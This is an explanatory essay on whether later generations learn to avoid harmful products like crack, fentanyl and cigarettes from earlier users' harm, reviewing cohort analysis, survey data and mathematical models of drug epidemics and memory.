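# Do later generations learn to resist harmful technologies?

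## What would count as a generation learning to resist a technology?

Generational learning happens when a later generation avoids a harmful product because it knows what the product did to earlier users. People often appeal to this idea when a new technology looks dangerous, arguing that young people will notice the harm to the first users and society will adapt. Researchers in public health, sociology and drug policy have studied parts of this process for cigarettes, opioids, gambling machines and social media, and often disagree about why use of a product fell.

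*The Acceleration of Addictiveness*, an essay by the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2010), contains the best-known version of the claim, that societies "eventually develop antibodies to addictive new things". The antibodies are customs, and Graham's main example is cigarettes. He compared the early spread of smoking to an infection in a population with no immunity. Smoking became so common that even households without smokers, including the one he grew up in, kept ashtrays for guests. Then knowledge of the dangers spread and customs changed, and over about 20 years smoking went from normal to "a rather seedy habit". Graham granted that legislation caused much of the change, but held that the laws could not have passed if customs had not already shifted.

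Graham's essay gives reasons to doubt that society will adapt in time. Graham estimated that customs took "on the order of 100 years" to adapt to cigarettes. Technological progress keeps concentrating things people like into things they like too much, as when opium became heroin, and Graham thought this was happening faster and faster. If customs form no faster than before, they will protect people from a shrinking share of new addictions. Existing products can also grow more addictive while people are using them, which is how Graham got hooked on the internet. But Graham didn't measure the acceleration, and it may not be real, because inventors may have found the easiest ways to concentrate pleasure first. One example recalled from one person's lifetime is also too little evidence to show whether societies form protective customs at all.

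### What the claim requires

The suffering of early users can protect later ones only if the harm becomes visible and people trace it to the product. Young people then have to learn about the harm, preferably before they start using the product, and act differently as a result. Finally, the lesson has to apply to the next version of the product too.

Any of these steps can fail. Tracing fails when users do not know what they are taking. Midgette and Reuter (2026) point out in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* that many Americans who buy methamphetamine do not realise it contains fentanyl, a very potent synthetic opioid. Warning young people can take organised effort. Mann (2025), in *Drug deaths plummet among young Americans as fentanyl carnage eases*, describes how Jon and Jennifer Epstein, whose 18-year-old son died in 2020 after taking a counterfeit pill, joined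 a group of parents who spread the warning "One pill can kill" through schools and social media. Deaths still stayed high for years.

Belief and behaviour are also less closely linked than they seem. *Recent rapid decrease in adolescents' perception that marijuana is harmful* drew on surveys of more than a million American students between 1991 and 2015. Belief that the drug was harmful fell quickly, but use did not rise with it. Young people may likewise come to see a technology as harmful without using it less.

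A generation learns when people who have never used a product decline to start because of what happened to those who did. Midgette and Reuter cite interviews with 52 people in two Midwestern cities about xylazine, a veterinary tranquilliser that dealers mix into fentanyl. Forty-six said they had responded by using less, taking the drug in a different way or stopping. But they were existing users protecting themselves, and what they know will be lost when they die unless younger people learn it.

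Institutions can also learn, and they can protect people who know nothing about the harm. American doctors wrote 46.8 opioid prescriptions per 100 people in 2019 and 37.5 in 2023, according to *Why have overdose deaths decreased?*. A patient who never receives the pills doesn't need to know what they did to others, but this protection lasts only as long as doctors keep prescriptions low.

Graham's antibodies are unplanned adaptation, meaning changes in habits and customs that nobody organises. Planned adaptation covers the laws, taxes, product rules, treatment and teaching that people adopt to reduce harm. In Graham's account, customs have to change before legislatures can act, so planned adaptation depends on unplanned adaptation. If customs sometimes change after the law does, waiting for them to change first is a poor plan.

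### Age, period and cohort effects

When fewer young people use a technology, generational learning is only one possible explanation. *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) defines the three kinds of change that researchers distinguish. Age effects come from people getting older. Period effects come from events at a particular time that affect everyone, such as a financial crash or an epidemic. Cohort effects come from when people were born, and often from habits they formed early and kept. Generational learning would be a cohort effect. *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) cites the demographer Norman Ryder's point that a society can change enormously even if no individual in it changes, because new people keep replacing the old. For example, smoking could disappear from a country even if every smoker continued until death, as long as no child ever started.

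The three effects are hard to tell apart. For example, a survey might ask people of three ages, in three different years, whether they use some product.

| Age | Users in 2000 | Users in 2010 | Users in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 30 | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| 40 | 30% | 20% | 10% |

In the top row, 20-year-olds in 2020 use the product a third as often as 20-year-olds did in 2000, which looks like learning. The diagonal shows a single birth cohort, people born in 1980, who are 20 in the first survey, 30 in the second and 40 in the third. Their use falls from 30% to 20% to 10%.

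Two different histories would produce exactly these figures. In one, the government raises the tax on the product every decade, and use drops by ten points at every age. Birth year makes no difference, so nobody has learned anything. In the other, the tax never changes. Each cohort starts ten points below the cohort born a decade earlier because it has seen more of the damage, and use within each cohort falls by ten points a decade as people get older and give the product up.

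The cause is that age always equals the current year minus the year of birth. If A, P and C are the changes in use per decade that come from age, period and cohort, then A + v, P − v and C + v fit the data exactly as well for any number v. In the tax history, A, P and C are 0, −10 and 0. Setting v to −10 gives −10, 0 and −10, which is the learning history, and setting it to −5 gives an even mixture of the two. Researchers call the full set of equally good answers the line of solutions. A larger survey would not help, because the same equation holds for every new respondent.

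Any statistical method that returns a single answer therefore relies on an assumption, which can be hard to see. Bell argues that the widely used hierarchical age-period-cohort model usually assumes there is no cohort trend, but a cohort trend is what a study of generational learning is looking for. *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends* describes a case from autism research in which one team separated age, period and cohort effects by imposing a constraint, and a critic then pointed out that the same method could as easily have led to the opposite conclusion.

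The gap between successive cohorts at the same age can still be measured. It equals P + C, so v cancels out and the gap is −10 in every version of the invented history. Researchers can therefore establish that today's 20-year-olds use less than earlier 20-year-olds did, though not yet why. The difficulty affects only straight-line trends, as Fosse and Winship stress, so a sudden break can still be detected. American teenagers' reported use of most drugs fell sharply between 2020 and 2021 and has stayed near that low since, according to NIH's *Reported use of most drugs remains low among U.S. teens* (2025). Such an abrupt fall, across so many drugs and during a pandemic, looks much more like a period effect than the result of gradual learning about each drug.

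Overdose deaths can appear to fall or rise depending on whether researchers compare the same age group in different years or follow the same people as they age. Mann reports that 40% fewer American teenagers died of overdoses in 2024. Dasgupta (2025), in *Generational Relevance of Recent Overdose Reductions*, counted by year of birth instead and found that deaths rose between 2022 and 2024 among people born from 2005 to 2011. Dasgupta inferred that older members of Generation Z had adopted protective habits, but that the same could not be said of the younger ones. This inference is shaky because the younger members were reaching the ages at which drug use tends to begin. Someone born in 2008, for example, went from about 14 to about 16 in that time. Deaths in that group could rise even if its members were more careful than any earlier cohort had been at 16.

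### Rival explanations for a fall in use

A product can lose users because it becomes more expensive, the law restricts it, supply runs out, or people switch to something else. Harm can also fall because the most vulnerable people have already died, been ruined or quit.

Several of these may have contributed to the recent fall in American overdose deaths. Mann gives provisional figures of more than 31,000 drug deaths among people under 35 in 2021 and roughly 16,690 in 2024. Jon Epstein interpreted the fall to mean that people in their twenties "beat fentanyl". Vangelov and colleagues (2026), in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, proposed instead that a supply disruption could explain much of the national decline after mid-2023.

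In *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*, Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026) tested the supply explanation region by region. If purity drives deaths, deaths should have risen as purity rose. Between July 2022 and September 2023 the official purity figure doubled, from 12.8% to 25.8%, yet fentanyl deaths fell by 45% in the Midwest, 20% in the Northeast and 15% in the South. They rose only in the West, by 9%. The team then compared overdose deaths with consumer price inflation, which has no pharmacological way to cause an overdose, and found a raw correlation of 0.63, well above the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Two series that rise and fall over the same years will correlate whether or not one causes the other, so a correlation between falling use and rising awareness doesn't show that awareness caused the fall. The purity figures came from law-enforcement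 seizures that were skewed towards wholesale batches in 2023 and 2024, so the poor fit may partly reflect bad data. Dasgupta and colleagues accept that local changes in supply can matter.

Midgette and Reuter, one of whom also co-wrote the supply-shock paper, put more weight on supply. They note that deaths from stimulants without fentanyl stayed almost flat, which suggests a cause specific to the fentanyl market and counts against the idea that people became warier of drugs in general. They also consider depletion. Fentanyl-related overdoses killed 403,000 people between 2015 and 2023, while a national survey estimated that only 816,000 people used the drug in 2023. On those figures, the deaths would have removed a large part of the population at risk, but Midgette and Reuter regard the survey estimate as far too low. They describe a second form of depletion, in which users adjust to a stronger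 drug and become less likely to overdose. That is better classed as adjustment by individual users, since nobody has left the population. New York City fits neither version well, because fentanyl had hit it hard by 2019 and its drug deaths still doubled over the next three years.

Switching to other drugs is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Dasgupta told Mann that alcohol and opioids were "on the outs with Gen Z", which had moved towards cannabis and psychedelics. That shift may well save lives, but people who change drugs have not necessarily learned to resist them. Price and law may also explain part of the fall in youth drinking in England without any learned resistance. In *Young people's explanations for the decline in youth drinking in England*, Whitaker, Curtis and colleagues (2023) surveyed 547 people aged 12 to 19. Affordability was mentioned by 22% of them, with 29% of those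 aged 16 to 19 mentioning it and 10% of the younger ones. In interviews, young people also said that legal restrictions had kept them out of pubs.

### Four tests

To count as learning to resist a technology, a later birth cohort must use less of it than an earlier cohort did at the same age. This is the easiest test to apply if a survey asked both cohorts the same question. The main American source is Monitoring the Future, which has surveyed final-year school students every year since 1975 and also follows people into adulthood.

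The gap between generations must also be larger than can be explained by price, law, supply, switching to other products, and the deaths of earlier users. Counting first-time users helps because people who never started cannot have died from the product, and because overdose-reversal drugs save lives without stopping anyone from starting. Comparing places with different taxes or laws can help test some of the other explanations.

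The lesson must also be observable in what people say and know. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to the Identification of Age–Period–Cohort Models* (Winship and Harding, 2008) separates the effects of age, period and cohort by measuring the process through which one of them works. If members of a later cohort were 40 percentage points more likely to know what a product did to its earlier users, and this knowledge lowered a person's chance of using it by 25 percentage points, knowledge would account for a 10-point gap in use between the cohorts (0.40 × 25). This estimate holds only if no hidden factor, such as a cautious temperament, makes people both better informed and less inclined to use the product.

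The reasons people give are weaker evidence. Harm was the most common explanation Whitaker and colleagues heard, at 32%, but they had asked why young people in general were drinking less, and the harms included vomiting and hangovers that older participants had experienced themselves. Little of this shows that anyone had learned from what happened to an earlier generation.

Last, the lesson must endure and carry over to new forms of the product. It may fade once young people no longer see the damage, which the social psychologist Lloyd Johnston calls generational forgetting. It may also be too narrow. *Monitoring the Future National Survey Results on Drug Use, 1975–2025* (Miech, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) found that use of nicotine pouches, small sachets tucked under the lip, was still rising among high school students in 2025. Over five decades the survey has added far more substances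 than it has dropped, so a lesson about any one product covers a shrinking share of the drugs a teenager may encounter.

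## Does seeing older users harmed put younger people off a drug?

Crack cocaine in New York is probably the clearest case of young people refusing a drug because they had watched it ruin others. Crack, a smokable form of cocaine that was cheap and easy to use, spread through the city between 1984 and 1986. By about 1990 young people in poor neighbourhoods had begun to despise it, and fewer and fewer of those who came of age afterwards started using it.

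### Crack in Manhattan

The main evidence comes from people under arrest. In 1987 the US Department of Justice began its Drug Use Forecasting programme, which eventually covered 24 cities. Every quarter, staff in each city interviewed about 225 to 250 men and 100 women who had been arrested, and collected urine samples. The samples were needed because only half of those who tested positive for cocaine admitted using it. The test detected cocaine taken in the previous two or three days but could not distinguish crack from powder. Among people who tested positive and admitted recent use, three-quarters said they had used crack.

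Golub and Johnson (1997), in *Crack's Decline*, compared arrestees aged 18 to 20 with arrestees of all ages. In Manhattan, 70% of the young group tested positive for cocaine in 1988, about the same as the overall rate. The young group's rate fell to 31% in 1991 and 22% in 1996, while the overall rate stayed near 70% until 1995. Several other cities also had a much steeper fall among the young.

| City | Positive for cocaine, aged 18–20 | Positive for cocaine, all arrestees |
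|---|---|---|
| Manhattan | 70% (1988) to 22% (1996) | about 70% (1988) to 62% (1996) |
| Los Angeles | 46% (1988) to 25% (1996) | 60% (1988) to 46% (1996) |
| Chicago | 49% (1993) to 22% (1996) | about 58% throughout |
| Detroit | 45% (1987) to 5% (1996) | 55% (1987) to 33% (1996) |

In Los Angeles, about 64% of arrestees born between 1955 and 1959 tested positive for cocaine in 1988, and their rate stayed at that level for years. Among those born in 1972, the rate was only 29%. This is evidence against a cocaine shortage as the cause of the decline, since a shortage should have affected users of every age. Golub and Johnson concluded that differences between birth cohorts could account for the whole decline in every city that had one except Houston, where many existing users seem to have stopped. Ageing could have hidden a general decline in Manhattan only if it made people in their thirties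 more likely to use crack at the same rate as the general decline made them less likely to, which is implausible.

A later study, *Cohort Changes in Illegal Drug Use Among Arrestees in Manhattan* (Golub and Johnson, 1999), describes three generations of people arrested between 1987 and 1997. Many of those born from 1945 to 1954 had started injecting heroin in the 1960s and early 1970s and were still injecting it in their thirties and forties. About 20% of New York arrestees tested positive for heroin in the early 1990s, and most of those who did were middle-aged. Those born from 1955 to 1969 had used cocaine and then become regular crack smokers in the 1980s. Those born since 1970 preferred "blunts", which combine marijuana with tobacco. *Crack Distribution and Abuse in New York* (Johnson, Dunlap and Tourigny) reports that fewer than 30% of the arrestees who reached adulthood in the 1990s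 tested positive for cocaine.

Johnson, Dunlap and Tourigny also described why young people stayed away. Between 1989 and 1997 their team interviewed 296 people involved with crack, more than 100 of them repeatedly. Many had made good money selling drugs in their teens and early twenties, then developed a heavy crack habit, lost their suppliers' trust and ended up as lookouts or go-betweens, often paid in drugs. Young people could see this happening on their own streets. "Crackhead" became an insult, and some youths began abusing the people they called crackheads. AIDS researchers looking for young African Americans who injected drugs in the inner city found almost none.

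But most of the 296 were in their thirties or forties, so the interviews reveal more about crack sellers than about the young people who avoided them. Johnson and colleagues based their account of the stigma on separate work with young people, published by Furst and colleagues in 1998 and 1999, which found that no street youth wanted to be called a crackhead. In VICE's *Why Every Generation Freaks Out About a New Drug*, the historian David Courtwright similarly said that Black teenagers in the 1990s saw a "thirsty crackhead" and decided to smoke marijuana instead.

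If young people were learning from older users, they learned quickly. Crack use among young arrestees in Manhattan began to fall about five years after the drug started spreading, whereas Graham thought customs took about a century to adapt to cigarettes. Crack did its damage fast and in public, so young people could easily see that the drug was the cause. Most of the older users themselves kept smoking it.

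### Policing, prices and the switch to marijuana

Price cannot explain why young New Yorkers avoided crack. A small amount usually cost $5, prices stayed level or fell for a dozen years, and cocaine remained as pure as at the height of the epidemic. City Limits, a New York magazine, later found that the price had barely changed even though there were virtually no new users.

Policing is a more plausible rival explanation, but the timing is wrong. By the mid-1990s police pressure had pushed many sellers indoors, and they had become unwilling to sell to strangers. This could have kept out beginners while leaving older customers supplied, which would look exactly like a cohort effect in the arrest figures. But most of the fall among young arrestees came between 1988 and 1991, and dealers were still selling crack openly on the kerb until 1990. Even later, Johnson and colleagues found that almost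 any buyer could get drugs within half an hour.

More aggressive policing could also have changed who was arrested. If police book more young people for minor offences, a smaller share of young arrestees will be hard-drug users, even if no one's drug use has changed. Police stepped up such tactics mainly after 1994, so this may have exaggerated the later part of the decline, but probably not the earlier part.

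The threat of prison probably did more to put young people off selling crack than off smoking it. Golub and Johnson summarised a study of more than 1,000 New York crack users that found no link between the severity of a sentence and later offending, although it could not measure the effect on people who had never started. *Crack in the Rear-View Mirror* argues that mass imprisonment drew more young people into the drug trade. Dealers regarded young sellers who smoked crack as unreliable, so some sellers may have avoided it to stay employable.

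Courtwright's teenagers chose marijuana because of what they knew about crack, so their switch was partly a result of learning, though it is sometimes treated as an alternative explanation. Having another drug available made it easier to reject crack, and marijuana happened to be much less dangerous. After heroin fell out of favour with young New Yorkers in the 1970s, the next cohort avoided it but took up cocaine and then crack.

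The aversion to crack has lasted. Golub and Brownstein (2013), in *Drug Generations in the 2000s*, found crack still common among older arrestees at all ten sites they studied, but not among younger ones. The aversion may not have extended to other forms of cocaine. *Binge alcohol and substance use across birth cohorts* compared Americans of different generations between 2007 and 2016. Millennials used crack less than Generation X (0.15% against 0.28%) but used cocaine more (1.31% against 0.70%). The Millennials were younger when surveyed, though, so age may explain some of these differences. Any aversion was short-lived in Houston, where the share of young arrestees testing positive fell to 15% in 1994 but was back at 35% two years later.

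Arrest records and fieldwork together are good evidence that seeing crack users harmed put younger people off crack. The evidence would be stronger if researchers had compared young people who had a crack-using relative with similar neighbours who did not. A cohort pattern alone is much weaker evidence. For example, *Changing age profile and incidence of injecting drug use initiation* found a sharp, lasting fall from the mid-1990s in the number of Australians starting to inject drugs, but could not establish the cause with certainty.

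### Does belief in a drug's dangers reduce its use?

Monitoring the Future, the American school survey, asks students how much people risk harming themselves if they try a drug once or twice, use it occasionally or use it regularly. Researchers track the share who answer "great risk", which they call perceived risk, and the share who disapprove of using the drug. In 1998 three of the survey's researchers, Jerald Bachman, Lloyd Johnston and Patrick O'Malley, used these measures to analyse marijuana use. *Generational forgetting* (Clark, 2012) summarises their finding that use falls as perceived risk and disapproval rise.

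Miech and colleagues report that perceived risk and marijuana use moved in opposite directions from 1975 to 2000, but this does not show which drove the other. Students who use a drug are less likely to call it dangerous, perhaps because they want to justify using it. If a drug became scarce and fewer students used it, fewer would have a reason to play down its dangers, and perceived risk would rise.

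The share of final-year students who saw great risk in trying cocaine jumped from 34% in 1986 to 48% in 1987, the year use first fell significantly. Perceived risk began falling in 1992, and use started rising a year later. By 1999 the share who had used cocaine in the past year had doubled from 3.1% to 6.2%. In 2001 the survey's researchers predicted that ecstasy use would not decline until more young people saw the drug as dangerous. Perceived risk was already climbing, and use fell over the next two years. These sequences suggest that beliefs about risk can affect use, but they could be coincidental, because the survey is annual and there are only a few turning points.

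Since 2000, the link between perceived risk and drug use has been much weaker. The share of final-year students who saw great risk in regular cannabis use fell from 58% in 2000 to 22% in 2021 without a lasting rise in use. Miech and colleagues suggest that the decline of cigarette smoking, which strongly predicts cannabis use, may have prevented a rise. If so, the fall in perceived risk still encouraged cannabis use, but the decline in smoking offset that effect. Misuse of prescription opioids fell from 9% of final-year students in 2011 to 2% in 2025 without a matching change in perceived risk. Over the same period, students came to see the drugs as harder to get.

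Even where believing that a drug is dangerous does reduce use, that belief can come from vivid individual cases rather than from watching an older generation. Such cases can make a drug seem more or less dangerous than it is. Miech and colleagues attribute much of the change in attitudes to cocaine to the deaths of two sports stars, Len Bias and Don Rogers, in 1986, along with heavy news coverage and anti-drug campaigns. Early reports made the story more frightening by saying, wrongly, that Rogers had never used cocaine before. Students may also learn from users who appear to do well. Perceived risk for steroids fell by six points in 1999, after a record-breaking season by the baseball player Mark McGwire, who had been taking a related substance.

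### Generational forgetting

Johnston and colleagues use generational forgetting to explain why drugs return. In a 2014 passage reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Generational Forgetting*, they describe how LSD and methamphetamine, both widely used in the 1960s, lost popularity as their harms became known and came back in the 1990s. By then, a new generation of teenagers had replaced those who had heard about bad trips and flashbacks.

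The rebound of the 1990s fits this account fairly well. In 1991, 84% of final-year students saw great risk in regular LSD use, but perceived risk then dropped sharply until 1997. Between 1991 and 1995, the share of final-year students who had used heroin in the past year rose from 0.4% to 1.1%, also after a fall in perceived risk. The rebound started among school students, whereas the epidemic of the 1960s began on college campuses. If fading memory was responsible, the youngest people should have been affected first.

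During the same years, young people in Manhattan were avoiding both crack and heroin, possibly because they could still see the damage. Many people who had started on heroin in the 1960s or crack in the 1980s were still using it in the same neighbourhoods, while a teenager elsewhere might never have met anyone harmed by LSD. Young people may avoid a drug for longer where they can still see the people it harmed, a possibility that researchers have explored with mathematical models of drug epidemics.

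Perceived risk has since fallen for several drugs. The share of final-year students who saw great risk in trying ecstasy fell from 60% in 2005 to 46% in 2019. Among students two years younger, the share who saw great risk in regularly using inhalants, such as glue or solvents, fell from 76% in 2001 to 50% in 2025. Some of these declines may reflect unfamiliarity with the drug more than a belief that it is safe, because the total used to calculate each percentage includes students who say they are unfamiliar with the drug.

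Drug use has not always risen again when young people forgot a drug's harms. LSD use fell after 2001 even though students had become less worried about it, probably because the drug became much harder to find after a major laboratory closed in 2000. Johnston and colleagues conclude that today's students are vulnerable if the supply returns. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any rise in use would be taken as confirmation that students have forgotten, while the lack of a rise could be explained by their not yet having had easy access to the drug.

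Organised teaching can partly replace memory of a drug's harms. After an advertising campaign about inhalants began in 1995, perceived risk jumped and use declined in all three grades surveyed, at a time when attitudes to most other drugs had not yet improved. But the sociologist Craig Reinarman told VICE that "just say no" education made it harder to pass on the ways experienced users had found to limit a drug's risks, because lessons that discuss only abstinence leave no room for such advice.

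### Why do American teenagers use fewer drugs now?

In 2025, 66% of final-year students had used no alcohol, cannabis or nicotine in the past month, up from 24% in 1976. The figure was a record 91% among 13- and 14-year-olds. *Teen Marijuana Use Hits All-Time Low As More States Legalize It* (Angell, 2026) reports that 12.9% of high school students in the latest federal school survey used marijuana. *Federal survey shows promising trends for youth mental health and drug use* (Shastri, 2026) reports that fewer adolescents were starting to drink, vape or use marijuana, based on a national household survey.

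Learned caution does not explain most of this. The share of final-year students who reported recent binge drinking fell from 41% in 1981 to 8.7% in 2025, but students did not become much more worried about it. In 2025, 42% saw great risk in binge drinking every weekend, which is within the range that Miech and colleagues give for 1987 to 2019.

Nicotine vaping is a better candidate, but it was too new for final-year students to have watched an older generation suffer from it. On a comparable basis, the share of these students who saw great risk in regular vaping rose from 27% in 2017 to about 50% in 2025. Use in the past year rose to 35% by 2020 and then fell to 20%. Public health campaigns may have contributed to recent declines, according to ABC News' *Why alcohol and drug use may be declining among young Americans* (2026). The students probably learned about the risks from campaigns, news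 reports and each other.

Changes in social life explain the breadth of the decline better. NIH attributed the sudden drop in 2020–21 largely to the pandemic, which disrupted drug supplies and teenagers' social lives. Miech and colleagues suggest the pandemic may also have broken up groups of friends who used drugs together and recruited younger students, which would explain why use did not rise again when schools reopened. Douglas Smith, a researcher at the University of Illinois, told WBCO's *Teen drug use remains low* that teenagers can now be with their friends online "without using substances", whereas earlier generations went to the woods or a party to drink.

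Less time together cannot fully explain the decline, at least for alcohol. The share of final-year students who had drunk in the past year was already falling in the late 1990s, long before smartphones or the pandemic, and went from 75% in 1997 to 41% in 2025. If students avoid drugs because they rarely encounter them, that doesn't show they would refuse them. Heroin and cocaine use rose slightly in 2025. Past-year heroin use among final-year students went from 0.2% to 0.9%, although 84% of them saw great risk in using heroin regularly. The increase may not last, since it covers only one year and started from a very low level.

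## How long must a memory of harm last to prevent the next epidemic?

In 1987 the historian David Musto proposed that a drug epidemic ends once young people have seen what the drug does to its users, and that the drug returns when a later generation no longer remembers. A historian writing on the blog Points describes this pattern as partly "cycles of learning and forgetting". Johnston's generational forgetting corresponds to the second half of Musto's hypothesis. The first half, about learning, is more controversial.

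*Understanding Drug Trends* (2003) accepts that drugs come and go in cycles but argues that people learn only from casualties in their own generation, so the next generation has no memory of them and firmly believes itself invulnerable. The guide's conclusion that there is "no historical evidence" of learning between generations is too strong, because young people in Manhattan avoided crack after watching it ruin people 10 or 20 years older. Both accounts still imply that protection weakens when the casualties are out of sight. Neither indicates how quickly this happens, so researchers turned to mathematical models to estimate it.

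### Light users recruit and heavy users deter

In *A dynamic model of drug initiation*, Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (1999) built Musto's hypothesis into a model of cocaine use in the United States. Two decades later, *Opioid agonist treatment scale-up and the initiation of injection drug use* called their model the most commonly used of its kind.

The model divides people into non-users, light users and heavy users. Light users have taken cocaine in the past year but less than weekly, and heavy users take it at least weekly. An average heavy user consumes about seven times as much as an average light user. If L is the number of light users and H the number of heavy users, they change each year as follows:

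Change in L = I − (a + b)L

Change in H = bL − gH

Here I is the number of people who start using the drug in a year, a is the share of light users who quit, b is the share who become heavy users, and g is the share of heavy users who stop or die. The model holds the number of non-users constant because it is so large.

Musto's hypothesis enters through I. In a 2001 review, Behrens and Tragler, who both worked on the model, explain the three assumptions behind it. Light users recruit new users, usually friends or siblings. Heavy users recruit nobody, because they look ill or are too old to mix with teenagers, but they give the drug a bad reputation. A few people also start on their own, out of curiosity or because they are switching from another drug. One formula with these properties is:

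I = t + sL × e^(−qH/L)

Here t is the number of people who start on their own, s is the number each light user would recruit a year if there were no heavy users, and q measures how strongly heavy users put people off. The constant e is about 2.718, and the last term shrinks quickly as H/L grows. Battista (2015), in *A comparison of heroin epidemic models*, used the same exponential term for heroin, reasoning that non-users see the damage to heavy users first hand.

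The drug's reputation depends on the ratio of heavy to light users. Even a large number of addicts may deter few people if most users they meet have jobs and families and seem fine.

This example uses s = 0.6 and q = 7, and ignores t. Early in an epidemic there might be 6 million light users and 0.5 million heavy users. Without deterrence, the light users would recruit 3.6 million people a year (0.6 × 6 million). The ratio H/L is 0.083, so deterrence multiplies this by e^(−0.58), or 0.56, which leaves about 2 million. Some years later there might be 4 million light users and 2 million heavy users. The ratio is then 0.5 and the multiplier is 0.03, so light users recruit about 70,000 people a year, a drop of 96%, even though the number of light users has fallen by only a third.

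In this model, light users take time to become heavy users, so a drug at first looks safer than it is and spreads quickly. Heavy users then accumulate and deter others from starting, and recruitment collapses. Eventually the heavy users stop or die, which removes the deterrent, and Behrens and Tragler note that repeated epidemics can occur.

### Why treating heavy users could increase drug use

In the original model, a heavy user deters other people only while still using heavily, so treating that person removes the deterrent. Behrens and colleagues found that reducing the number of heavy users early in an epidemic could be counterproductive, because it would hide the drug's risks from people who had not yet tried it.

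The effect of treatment depends heavily on timing. In the illustrative example, if treatment cured 100,000 of the 0.5 million heavy users in the early phase, light users would recruit about 250,000 more people a year. Curing 100,000 of the 2 million heavy users in the later phase would add only about 14,000 recruits a year, because many heavy users would remain to put people off.

In *Optimal Control of Drug Epidemics*, Behrens and Tragler used the model to work out how a government should divide its spending between prevention and treatment. The cheapest plan in the model was to spend heavily on prevention at the start and switch to treatment once the epidemic had matured, with only a brief overlap. They called parts of this result "awkward" because letting a person suffer could be better for society in the model than helping that person recover.

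The result depends on the assumption that heavy users recruit no one, which is false for some drugs. *Opioid agonist treatment scale-up* draws on evidence that people who inject drugs sometimes help others inject for the first time, and that they are less likely to do so once they enter treatment with a drug such as methadone. Treatment could therefore reduce recruitment to injected drugs even in the early phase.

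Heavy users can also make a drug easier to buy. Moore and Pacula (2021) explain in *Causes and Consequences of Illicit Drug Epidemics* that a larger market leaves fewer police per seller. Each seller then runs a smaller risk of arrest and can charge less. Lower prices could attract new users while the sight of addicts repels them.

### Giving the model a memory

People do not immediately forget an addict who recovers or dies, and a death from drugs may be more memorable than the addiction was. A revised model therefore replaces H in the deterrence term with E, the number of past and present heavy users whom society still remembers.

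With this change, the 100,000 people who recover early in the epidemic still count towards E, so curing them does not suddenly make the drug look safe. Behrens and Tragler report that treatment is now counterproductive only if society lets the memory of harm fade. In this version, prevention is also worth paying for throughout the epidemic.

The revision still gives one day of heavy use the same weight as ten years, so a third version counts years of heavy use instead. But that version assumes that a recovered addict deters people as much as a current one. Young people who see addicts recover may conclude that the damage is temporary.

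The protection a memory offers depends on how fast it fades. If it fades at a steady 5% a year, the share left after 25 years is e^(−0.05 × 25), or 29%. By the time a child born at the height of the epidemic became a parent at 25, society would have lost more than two-thirds of the memory.

Whether 29% is enough depends on how many people are using the drug. Suppose 2 million people had become heavy users by the time a drug disappeared, and dealers later bring it back and find 250,000 light users. Suppose also that a fifth of light users quit or become heavy users each year. Light use will then grow only if each light user recruits more than 0.2 people a year. Each recruits 0.6 × e^(−7E/L), where E is the number of heavy users society remembers and L is the number of current light users, so light use grows only if E is less than about 16% of L. With 250,000 light users, the number of remembered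 heavy users would have to fall from 2 million to about 39,000.

| Memory lost per year | Memory left after 25 years | Years until 250,000 light users could start a new epidemic | Years until 1 million light users could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 79 | 51 |
| 10% | 8% | 39 | 25 |
| 20% | 1% | 20 | 13 |

With these invented figures, a memory can fade a lot and still stop a small outbreak, because remembered addicts far outnumber the few people offering the drug. A sudden flood of cheap supply that created a million light users would overcome the memory decades earlier. Small changes in q would alter the number of years a good deal, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The formula may also exaggerate the power of old memories, since a teenager offered a pill by a friend probably doesn't weigh that friend against everyone the drug ruined 50 years ago.

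The risk of another epidemic also depends on how much a society cares about future costs. In *Why present-oriented societies undergo cycles of drug epidemics*, Behrens, Caulkins and colleagues (2002) asked what a government should do if it wants to minimise the total cost of drug use and treatment but gives less weight to costs that are further away. At a discount rate of 5% a year, harm 25 years away counts for 29% as much as the same harm today. In their model, when memory faded moderately quickly, the cheapest treatment policy was a cyclical one, with drug use rising and falling repeatedly, unless the discount rate was quite low.

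"Optimal" here means only that the policy minimises costs as that government counts them. People who become addicted in the next epidemic would presumably count them differently. But the result means better records of past harm may not be enough, because a government could know that another epidemic was likely and still decide that preventing it was not worth the money.

### How well do the models fit?

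The original model reproduces the general shape of the American cocaine epidemic, but this is weaker evidence for the model than it may seem. The researchers tried about 60 formulas for I and chose one of the five that best fit the number of people starting cocaine each year from 1970 to 1991. Those 22 annual figures cover only one rise and fall, so with that many formulas, some were bound to fit fairly well. In *Dynamic models of the US cocaine epidemic*, Knoll and Zuba (2004) soon used updated data to look for a new formula.

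The real peak in light use was higher and sharper than the model's. Behrens and Tragler suggest that events outside the model, such as the death of Len Bias and a jump in cocaine prices in late 1989, explain some of the difference. Holzhacker noted in *An analysis of initiation in a two stage optimal control model* (2008) that if seeing more and more addicts deters people from trying a drug, the number of new users should decline gradually. But earlier research had reported a rather sudden decline in the number of Americans starting cocaine, which is more consistent with a shock, such as a famous death or a change in supply.

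Behrens and Tragler report that adding a memory hardly changed the fit, and that the numbers of light and heavy users followed almost the same paths as before. The researchers added it because it was realistic and removed an inhumane policy conclusion. One cocaine epidemic could not show whether the memory was real or how quickly it faded. Its size is also hard to estimate because nobody can count remembered harm directly, but Behrens and Tragler cite a later study that estimated the values for the version based on years of heavy use.

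We also cannot tell from the models whether an epidemic will return. In *High and Low Frequency Oscillations in Drug Epidemics*, Caulkins, Gragnani and colleagues (2005) added to their model people who try a drug, dislike it and briefly put others off. The model fit recent American data reasonably well, with one large peak and then a decline towards a steady level. But slightly different parameter values produced repeated epidemics, about as far apart as the cocaine peaks of around 1910 and 1980.

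With the invented figures in the table, a gap of 70 years would require society to lose roughly 4% to 6% of its memory a year. That seems plausible, but young Americans in the 1930s may have avoided cocaine because they couldn't get it, rather than because they remembered its harm. Moore and Pacula describe how federal regulation from 1914 drove cocaine and opioids onto the black market and made them much more expensive.

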